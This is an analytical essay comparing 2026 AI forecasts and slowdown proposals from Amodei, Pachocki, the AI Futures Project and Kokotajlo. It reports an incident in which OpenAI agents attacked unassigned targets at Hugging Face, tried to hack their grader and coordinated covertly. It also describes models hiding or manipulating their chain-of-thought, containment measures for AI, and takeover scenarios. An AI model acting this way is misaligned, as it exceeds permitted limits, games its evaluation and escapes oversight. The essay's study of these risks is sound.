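Amodei defends flexible rules in a footnote to the June essay. If a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, he writes, the ones that turn out to matter very little may take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. He says Anthropic has seen this happen several times with its own policy. An argument he made in January also bears on the pledge: if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. On this view, if Anthropic paused alone, it would lose its position without making the world much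 safer.

The footnote is a good reason to keep changing the list of tests, but not to drop the promise to stop when a test goes badly. Anthropic could rewrite its requirements every six months and still promise to pause whenever it found a serious danger it couldn't control. The argument about competitors does apply to the promise, but critics can answer that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A pledge to pause is useful only if the company keeps it even when pausing hurts its business. If Anthropic drops the pledge as competition gets tougher, outsiders have reason to doubt its other voluntary commitments.

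A more charitable reading is that Anthropic no longer wants to accept alone a restriction that it wants the law to impose on everyone. Amodei had already warned that companies might remove their biological weapon filters to save money, and that no single company could solve this voluntarily. A government veto would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so he can ask for one and still consistently give up a unilateral pledge. But until Congress passes such a law, neither a veto nor a pledge protects the public.

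### The AI Futures Project's dates

When "AI 2027" came out, Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, the latest among its authors. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project says the model behind the scenario gave December 2028, but Lifland moved his own date later to allow for unforeseen problems.

The group's later forecasts use three milestones, which press reports often merge. The group counts an AI as an automated coder once the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's charts, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The third milestone is superintelligence. Headlines can therefore present a later date for the automated coder as news about AGI, or about the end of the world. On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a clarification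 subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings".

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Within the authors' range of 2028 to 2030 | 2030 |
| 31 December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the others because Lifland describes the superhuman coder as a somewhat harder milestone than the automated coder. Between April and December 2025 he gave a later date even though the milestone was easier, so his view of AI progress had changed by more than the two years in the table.

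In April, the forecast dates moved earlier, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the reasons. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought the length of task AI can complete was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. If an automated coder were ten doublings away, this change alone would bring it 15 months closer.

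Kokotajlo also changed his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, this moves his forecast about another six months earlier. Unlike the faster trend, this change reflects a judgment about what an automated coder must be able to do, so readers who were less impressed by the model could reasonably keep the later date. The "AI 2027" medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

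In August the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly and added two new methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the group assumes the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was then 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. The other rows change one of his estimates at a time.

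| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift of an automated coder | Months needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | April 2030 |

This method depends much less on the chosen endpoint than forecasts based on task length do, which is one reason the group prefers it. But it depends heavily on the starting uplift, which nobody knows well. METR measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated about 4 in an April survey, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgment about how to weigh these and other estimates.

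All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and already had a date in mind. They concede that they may have been subconsciously biased, although they mostly avoided looking at the results first. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the model's forecast was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

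From August, the group's dates also assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible. The group had never made clear whether its earlier dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and its members had made different assumptions. Anyone who expects governments to intervene should expect later dates than the new forecasts give.

### How "AI 2027" was doing

The group also checks its forecasts by comparing events with the scenario. In April it thought events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. At 75%, nine months of the scenario take a year. The AI Futures Project calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

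The scenario's section on early 2026 was titled "Coding Automation", and the group reasonably counts this as a success. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion by February, nine months after its release. China's best models were about seven months behind, close to the six months in the scenario. But the scenario also described the Chinese government merging its AI projects by mid-2026, and the group saw no sign of this. It described OpenBrain as secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees, while the group thought that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't secure even against their own AI agents. The largest quantitative error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI, at least on the survey the group had chosen as its measure.

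A more important miss was how much AI speeds up AI research. Progress on this measure was much slower than on the others, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The rest of "AI 2027" depends on this speed-up, so an average that includes revenue and data centers may make the scenario look more on track than it is.

On 10 November the AI Futures Project published another update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". That is a stronger claim than predicting an automated coder in 2027, since such a coder might still take months or years to produce an intelligence explosion.

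### The executive had the earlier date

In January 2026 Amodei, a serving AI company head, sounded more confident of fast progress than Kokotajlo, a former AI company employee. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029. Amodei saw a decent chance of powerful AI, a much higher bar, within one or two years and a very strong chance within a few. His wording is vague enough that the two forecasts could overlap, but it is hard to read his as the later one. In April the AI Futures Project noted that some AI company researchers it respected also expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and it counted this as weak evidence for earlier dates.

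This counts against the idea that people become free to predict rapid progress once they leave a lab. Current staff may know about models that outsiders haven't seen, or they may be too enthusiastic about their own work. Short timelines also help companies raise money. The two groups' forecasts aren't fully independent, since Kokotajlo's August forecast drew on surveys of Anthropic's staff.

| | Amodei, January | Amodei, June | AI Futures Project, April and August |
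|---|---|---|---|
| Dates or probabilities? | Half | Half | Yes |
| Worst outcome? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Own side's failures? | Yes | Half | Yes |
| Says what it leaves out? | Yes | Half | Yes |

The AI Futures Project's updates are technical notes about timing, so it would be unfair to fault them much for not discussing the worst outcome. Amodei's January essay does better on the third check than any other executive's text so far, because he reports what went wrong with Claude in testing. Anthropic had already published some of these results, and he could present one problem as solved, so the admissions carried fairly little risk. In June he admits that Anthropic's safety policy had sometimes focused on the wrong things, but he doesn't mention that the company had just removed its pledge to pause. Readers would want to know this when he asks them to trust the government with a veto.

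## July to November 2026: "AI 2040: Plan A" beside the executives' calls to slow down

The AI Futures Project published "AI 2027" in April 2025 and left its policy recommendations for later. They appeared in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. By mid-September, Pachocki and Amodei were also asking for slower progress, although Amodei had called it "fundamentally untenable" in January. Kokotajlo's group wanted governments to impose a ten-year delay, while Amodei hoped for a year or two and wanted companies to start without waiting for governments.

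### A deal that works without trust

Alexander (2026) explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the American government in the scenario makes only good decisions, while China and every other country behave as the authors think they really would. He did some of the writing for the scenario, as he did for "AI 2027", but he and the team left his name off it so that he could discuss it more freely.

"AI 2040: Plan A" starts much like "AI 2027". After a series of alarming AI models in the late 2020s, the American government becomes convinced that it is losing control of events, but analysts warn that China would pull ahead if America slowed down alone. The President therefore proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. "Plan A" argues that China might well accept, because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

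Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It does this by controlling chips:

- Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Both governments order these firms to supply licensed customers only, and inspectors from both countries check that they obey.
- Most existing chips are in data centers the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Sales records lead to most of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them.
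- The two countries move the chips they have found to licensed data centers, where each side's auditors can see what the other's chips are doing. The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one to two years.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists the principles behind the deal. Besides buying time, the deal would require companies to publish how they design, train and align their frontier models. Several companies in several countries would stay at about the same level, so that no single project could dominate. This addresses a problem with the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", in which a small committee ended up in charge of the world's most powerful AI. The deal should also be reversible. If it collapsed, each country could destroy the chips that the other had added since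 signing, for instance with built-in kill switches, so neither would gain by stockpiling chips and then leaving.

Existing companies would keep training and selling AI up to a capability ceiling, which the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of the best human experts and set billions of copies to work on alignment. Since nobody could be sure these systems were aligned, the plan depends on confining them. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out of the building would take decades, guards would search people for storage devices, and AI from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behavior and report it to human monitors. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling stays below that level.

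In the story, people give the AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons, in about 2040, once they are very certain that it is aligned. Human leaders still make policy, but a president who attempts a coup can't launch the missiles. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says this timing is partly for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AI asked for time until 2100 to make sure, people should agree.

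### An economy that nearly doubles every year

Although Plan A slows AI down, life would still change extremely quickly in the 2030s. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized the Kokotajlo interview for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the middle of the decade. A footnote in the scenario puts growth over the whole decade at about 200-fold, an average of 70% a year.

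The American government would distribute this wealth through a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, whereas an economy that doubles annually would grow only fourfold. The payment depends on the supply of computing power, so the authors must expect that supply to grow far faster than everything else. The dividend is better read as a sign of how much wealth they expect than as a budget.

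If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, America's would become nine times larger relative to China's within ten years, and China would have good reason to fear this. The two governments would therefore confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that both could monitor.

Alexander argues that Plan A should satisfy people who want rapid progress, because it would bring a cure for cancer by 2035. In his 2024 essay, Amodei expected cancer deaths to fall by 95% by some point between 2031 and 2036 if AI developed quickly. The former insider's group therefore expects about the same medical progress with a ten-year delay to superintelligence as the executive expected without one. If both are right, the delay would do patients very little harm, because AI at the level of top experts would be enough to make that progress.

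### Objections to Plan A

The plan's supporters accept that a slowdown can also last too long, partly because inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden chips to build a dangerous military AI would need more than ten years to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

That may be too optimistic. A country with 1.5% of its chips would need algorithms about 67 times more efficient to match what all of them could do when the deal began. This would take less than four years at the historical rate that Aschenbrenner used, half an order of magnitude a year. The longer estimate could still be right, since the hidden researchers would have few chips to test ideas on, and an intelligence explosion may require far more computing power than the country had at the start. But the plan's transparency rule would require companies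 to publish their training methods, so a secret project could copy improvements that it couldn't have discovered itself.

Other objections are political. A reader who praised the scenario in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it assumed politicians would adopt the safety community's view of AI by 2028, including the idea that AI policy and China policy are inseparable. The reader also asked why the government wouldn't take over the AI companies, as Aschenbrenner had predicted, since it has the legal powers and voters dislike the companies. Kokotajlo's group has good reason not to want a takeover, which would concentrate power, but that doesn't make it unlikely.

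People who want to stop AI altogether have the opposite complaint. They ask why two governments that can find and monitor nearly all the world's chips should let AI advance at all. Alexander answers that treaties don't last. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia, expired in 2026, and by his count the Iran nuclear deal barely survived two years. If countries did nothing for fifty years and the agreement then collapsed, the race would resume where it had stopped. One possible reply is that countries could destroy most of their chips first, so a new race would start much further back. The two sides disagree partly about how long a treaty can last and partly about whether alignment research needs advanced AI to make progress.

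I find none of these as difficult as the problem of judgment.

 

Somebody has to decide whether an AI is safe enough to raise the ceiling, which auditors can't determine by counting chips. The evidence will often be ambiguous, and leaders who want the benefits will be tempted to explain the warnings away. In "AI 2027", the committee that saw such evidence about Agent-4 split 6–4. A threat to destroy chips can deter a country from cheating, but it can't prevent both countries from mistakenly judging an AI safe in good faith.

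### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, days after Plan A came out, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had assigned, sacrificed individual members for the group and tried to hack the program grading it. Pachocki adds that the agents obeyed one rule, against manipulating people, but broke others. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had spent months training models that shared what amounted to a message board, and discovered this only after the attack.

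### Pachocki on losing sight of what AI is thinking

"An Alien Mind" appeared on OpenAI's website on 6 September. Pachocki writes that internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He is concerned that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

Much of the essay explains why he doesn't fully trust OpenAI's alignment methods. Developers can reward a model for behaving well, but it may not behave well in situations unlike those it trained on. They can also build on the good behavior a model has learned from human writing. But if they then train it hard enough on difficult goals, it can learn to bend its principles to justify whatever achieves those goals.

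Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI has depended on reading its models' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. The company rewards a model for its results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which puts indirect pressure on the reasoning too.
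- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

"AI 2027" predicted that people would lose access to AI reasoning when companies adopted neuralese. Pachocki describes a gradual loss with different causes, which is also a problem for Plan A. Alexander expects monitors to be able to read AI reasoning in the 2030s because companies that no longer have to race will have no reason to make it unreadable. But models may become able to reason without writing simply by becoming more capable, and a treaty wouldn't prevent that in models below its ceiling. Pachocki is hopeful that research can improve monitoring, for instance by combining written reasoning with signals from inside the model.

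He thinks the best argument for training smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect computer systems against hostile AI. But he rejects racing at all costs. He wants safety standards that companies must meet before they develop more capable models, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until those standards exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

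OpenAI's own plans are hard to reconcile with this. Pachocki says the company directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, yet he doubts that the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI research. He is frankly describing a race, in which each company may prefer that everyone slow down but still go fast if the others do. On the day his essay appeared, OpenAI reported on its progress in automating research. Fortune (2026) noted that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August and that some teams had stopped holding help sessions because agents now solved most of the problems.

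### Why Amodei changed his mind

Six days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". By pacing he means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. He doesn't mean halting training.

He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which did little damage but alarmed him because he thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He warns against dismissing the attack as one company's failure, because similar but less severe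 incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't have done much with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, which he says makes them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes alignment researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

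This is a good argument about laboratory research, but governments could have spent a pause in 2023 writing laws, training inspectors or negotiating with China, none of which requires a deceptive AI to study. Amodei himself says that pacing would allow more time for public deliberation, as it would have in 2023. A better defense of his position may be that the public will tolerate only so much delay, so any delay should come when researchers can use it.

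He proposes three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working on their premises in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.
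2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. They would need government support for this because some agreements between them could be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognizing that compliance will be hard to verify.

Neither of his reasons for changing his mind addresses the objection he raised in January, that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his later estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless China slowed down as well.

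Amodei's answer is to hold China back by other means. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains its model on the output of a competitor's model. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, slower progress in America would slow them too. But nobody outside those companies knows how much they depend on copying, or how much time these measures would gain.

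### Agreement from competitors, refusal from governments

In July, Altman said that we are "in the singularity", a slightly stronger claim than his 2025 statement that humanity was past the event horizon. In September he said he agreed with Amodei about pacing and that it had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. He also promised to admit embedded evaluators. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Elon Musk, who posted "Dario is right", endorsed the whole plan.

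According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That proposal differs from a slowdown. Withholding models from customers does nothing to prevent an intelligence explosion, as OpenBrain's strategy in "AI 2027" illustrates.

Amodei most needed help from the American and Chinese governments, but neither was enthusiastic. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Altman responded by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. China dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

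China's reaction isn't surprising, because Amodei wanted to coordinate with it on safety while restricting its access to chips. Plan A offers China parity and the right to inspect American data centers. Those terms make the plan easier for China to accept but harder for an American president, who would have to give up a lead.

Governments took smaller steps later that month. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as voluntary. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he welcomed a new hotline on which America and China can report AI incidents to each other. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't slow AI development.

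### Part 2: a speed limit in law

By 30 November, when he published the second part of his essay, Amodei had begun to work with embedded evaluators at Anthropic and wanted Congress to act. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He doesn't say in that passage what evidence would persuade the company, which matters because Anthropic had dropped its formal pledge to pause in February.

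He proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. They also report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators can block a model's training, internal use or release.
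3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
5. Regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, for which Amodei suggests no values.

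The first two principles cover companies' internal use of models, which his June proposal had left unclear. Under them, OpenBrain in "AI 2027" would have needed permission to use Agent-4 for research. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. Mowshowitz (2026) notes both points with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

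The most original idea is the waiting period, which gives people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control. If a company trained a much more capable model every six months, a 90-day wait would leave each new model only about half that time to work on its successor.

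The 90-day wait would delay progress more if AI were doing more of the research. If people still do most of it, they can keep working with older models during the wait, and the company loses little. But at the pace "AI 2027" gives Agent-4 in September 2027, the wait would postpone roughly 13 years' worth of algorithmic progress, less whatever older models achieved in the meantime. The rule would therefore delay progress most when the danger of an intelligence explosion was greatest.

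The waits would take a long time to add up to Amodei's "extra year or two", though. Even if all research stopped during each wait, a company would have to train four much more capable models to lose one year. With Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, the number would be 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. The thresholds in the fifth principle could cause a much longer delay, but nobody can estimate its length until an agency sets the thresholds.

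Anthropic had also put off the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. According to Diario TI, it moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, planned to move more than 100 others, and found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He says no incident caused the delay, which he calls "very substantial" given how close together the leading companies are.

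Freedom Bunker points out that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Amodei similarly argues that voluntary restraint is insufficient because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

### Plan A and pacing compared

| | Plan A, July | Pachocki, September | Amodei, September | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | Ten years | Not stated | A year or two | 60–90 days per major model, plus any delay from thresholds |
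| Who decides | American and Chinese governments | Companies at first; later whoever enforces shared standards | Companies at first, then governments | Congress and a qualified agency |
| Who verifies | Each country's auditors, using monitoring equipment | Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies | Embedded evaluators | Government or licensed testers; embedded evaluators |
| Role of China | Equal partner | Not named; he asks for international coordination | Partner on safety if possible; no advanced chips | The same |
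| What the rules would forbid | AI above a shared ceiling; chips outside licensed sites | Scaling without meeting safety standards | Unchecked progress beyond agreed limits | AI building its successor without people; models whose safety lags behind |
| What the author's own company gives up | Nothing, since it builds no AI | Will hold back scaling "as needed" | Some privacy, to evaluators | Six weeks of training time; some releases; 14 days per model |

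The AI Futures Project can recommend a ten-year delay more easily because it has no customers to lose to competitors, while six weeks of delay cost Anthropic something real. This doesn't show which delay is right. A chief executive may ask for too short a delay because his company would bear the cost, and a nonprofit may ask for too long a delay because it wouldn't.

They also disagree about how alignment research should proceed. Kokotajlo's group wants AI to stop at the level of top human experts until researchers have solved alignment, however long that takes. Amodei would let capabilities keep rising as long as safety keeps up. His approach is workable if researchers can measure safety about as well as they measure capability. Pachocki's account of declining chain-of-thought monitoring suggests that they currently can't, and that the gap between the two may be growing.

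"An Alien Mind" does better on the candor checks than anything else OpenAI's executives wrote in this period. Pachocki gets half marks on dates because he expects AI to increasingly drive its own development in "the next few years" but gives no probability. He also gets half marks on the worst outcome because he fears that people will lose control of the future but doesn't say what would happen to them. However, he reports that OpenAI's main monitoring method is becoming less reliable, and he tells readers that he has left out the benefits of AI and most of the company's other goals. He disclosed the monitoring problem while OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model it concerned, although he also praised Astra as better aligned than its predecessor.

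In his September essay, Amodei is only partly open about his own side's failures. He describes OpenAI's incident in detail but mentions Anthropic's in a few words.

### Marketing, a barrier to rivals or too little?

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote the first part, and its shares had been trading for eleven days when he published the second. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was already winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A warning that AI may soon build itself can also make an AI company sound more valuable. Parekh reports that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay.

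A rise in the share price shows how investors reacted to the news, though, not why Amodei wrote the essay. If he only wanted publicity, he could have warned about the dangers without postponing training or holding back products. Alberto takes the essay at face value because readers can find its weaknesses without knowing Amodei's motives. That seems the most useful approach, since the strength of the case for a waiting period doesn't depend on who makes it.

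Other critics think the proposed rules would protect Anthropic from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that established companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out. He also complains that Amodei, who discusses aligning AI at length, doesn't mention aligning the officials who could switch it off. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside evaluators would come from a network of safety organizations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

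Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, so it wouldn't directly burden most startups, though it could make it harder for one of them to reach the frontier. Congress could address the worry about evaluators by barring anyone who takes money from an AI company from doing the testing, or by letting government agencies do it. Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to address. Amodei's November proposal extends the blocking power from releases to training and internal use, so the safeguards against political abuse that he asked for in June would also need to be stronger.

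Critics on the other side think the proposal is far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Mowshowitz supports much of what Amodei asks for, but thinks Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set a good example, and that the example is "woefully inadequate". He also objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small.

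Amodei replies that a company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices when it leads, although he admits it would have some from second place. He also argues that a ban would leave AI development to authoritarian states. This is a serious objection to an American ban, but it doesn't apply to Plan A, under which China would have to stop at the same ceiling. To reject Plan A, he would need to show that China wouldn't sign or that inspectors couldn't catch it cheating.

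## The same people in different positions and before different audiences

Kokotajlo and Amodei differ in far more than their jobs, so comparing their texts can't show how much their jobs affect their forecasts. Comparing one person's writing before and after a job change removes some of the other differences, but not all, because AI keeps advancing and people change their minds for good reasons.

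Kokotajlo allows the best comparison because he published forecasts before, during and after his time at OpenAI. Altman wrote about the dangers of AI shortly before he co-founded OpenAI and again as its chief executive. There is less to compare for Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in 2026.

### The ending Kokotajlo left out

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) tells the story of the following five years of AI year by year, as "AI 2027" later did. Kokotajlo published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, while he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.

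The story's account of AI itself is fairly calm. Chatbots are entertaining but unreliable in 2022, and the hype becomes "insane" in 2023. By 2025 developers focus more on letting models run longer before they answer than on making them bigger. In 2026 AI assistants finally do useful work but have no visible effect on economic growth. The worst developments are political. AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into separate territories, and many Western governments can hardly function.

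Kokotajlo wrote in the introduction to *What 2026 looks like* that he meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." He never published the rest. In a later comment on the piece, he said that his median date in 2021 had been about 2029 and that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He said he had stopped because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to publish the finished part. In the introduction to "AI 2027" that Manuel reposted, he says that he "chickened out".

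Kokotajlo wasn't working for an AI company when he left the worst outcome he expected out of his story, but he seems to have been working for one when he disclosed it. In the comment, he mentions the reception of ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, and nonpublic things he had seen at OpenAI, where he worked from 2022 until April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). He wanted the missing ending on record because many readers who thought AGI was more than 20 years away had found his story plausible. He thought they hadn't noticed how close the AI in it already was to a takeover.

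The central event of "AI 2027", an AI takeover that begins around 2027, was in a draft Daniel Kokotajlo wrote before he worked at OpenAI, though the press often presents the scenario as a former insider's warning. He didn't publish the draft, so readers have to take his word for it, but he described it in a comment about two years before "AI 2027" came out and is unlikely to have invented it to match. He also said in the comment that most of the change in his forecast since 2021 came from public information.

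### How well he forecast from outside

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the 2021 scenario with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's best predictions were about the order in which the technology would develop. He expected text-prediction models to become chatbots, then systems that write "notes to self" as they work (now called chain of thought), and then groups of AI agents that check one another's output. He also got the years roughly right, which he puts down partly to luck.

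He admits to several misses. AI propaganda had much less visible effect than he had feared, although he isn't sure how anyone would measure it. The chip shortage didn't ease in 2024, because new factories took longer to build than he expected. He thought companies would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would use chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

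Collier raised most of these failures and Kokotajlo accepted them, which makes it less likely that he looks good only because he chose which predictions to discuss. The scenario is decent evidence that someone could forecast AI well in 2021 without access to a frontier company. Access doesn't guarantee accuracy, either. Kokotajlo mentions that a few people he knows at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Amodei, had expected AGI by now.

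### What changed when he left OpenAI

*AI Timelines*, a written conversation from November 2023, compares forecasts by Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy, Ege Erdil of Epoch and a participant introduced as "Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI". They estimated how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, while Cotra said 13 and Erdil said 40.

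Kokotajlo gave the shortest estimate partly because he expected training to need less computation than Cotra did. He thought companies could teach a model to handle projects that take weeks by training it mostly on short tasks and adding a small number of long ones. But he conceded that he had been wrong to assume at least one company would always take the fastest route to AGI. He now thought that over the next five years, a lack of conviction and of willingness to do tedious work might hold companies back more than a lack of computing power. He called this "a bit of a scary conclusion", presumably because companies can change their minds faster than they can expand chip production.

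| When he gave the forecast | Where he worked | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021, disclosed later | Center on Long-Term Risk | About 2029 |
| November 2023 | OpenAI | Late 2027 for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs; 2027 for AGI |
| Looking back on 2024 | No longer at OpenAI | 2027 for AGI |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Project | Late 2029 for an automated coder |
| April 2026 | AI Futures Project | Mid-2028 for an automated coder |

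The two AGI dates of 2027 come from a comment he made under *AI Timelines* when he reviewed that year's progress. He said his views hadn't changed much, even though he had left OpenAI in the meantime. His forecast later moved by more than two years because of evidence about AI. If OpenAI had been keeping him from stating his real expectations, we would expect his dates to jump forward when he left, and they didn't.

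Kokotajlo did become much more critical of OpenAI. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes him as saying he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". Later in 2024 he co-signed a letter to California's governor about SB 1047, a bill to regulate the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI opposed the bill. According to The Decoder, the signers wrote that they had resigned from the company because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop" its systems. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, also criticized OpenAI when he announced his resignation in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

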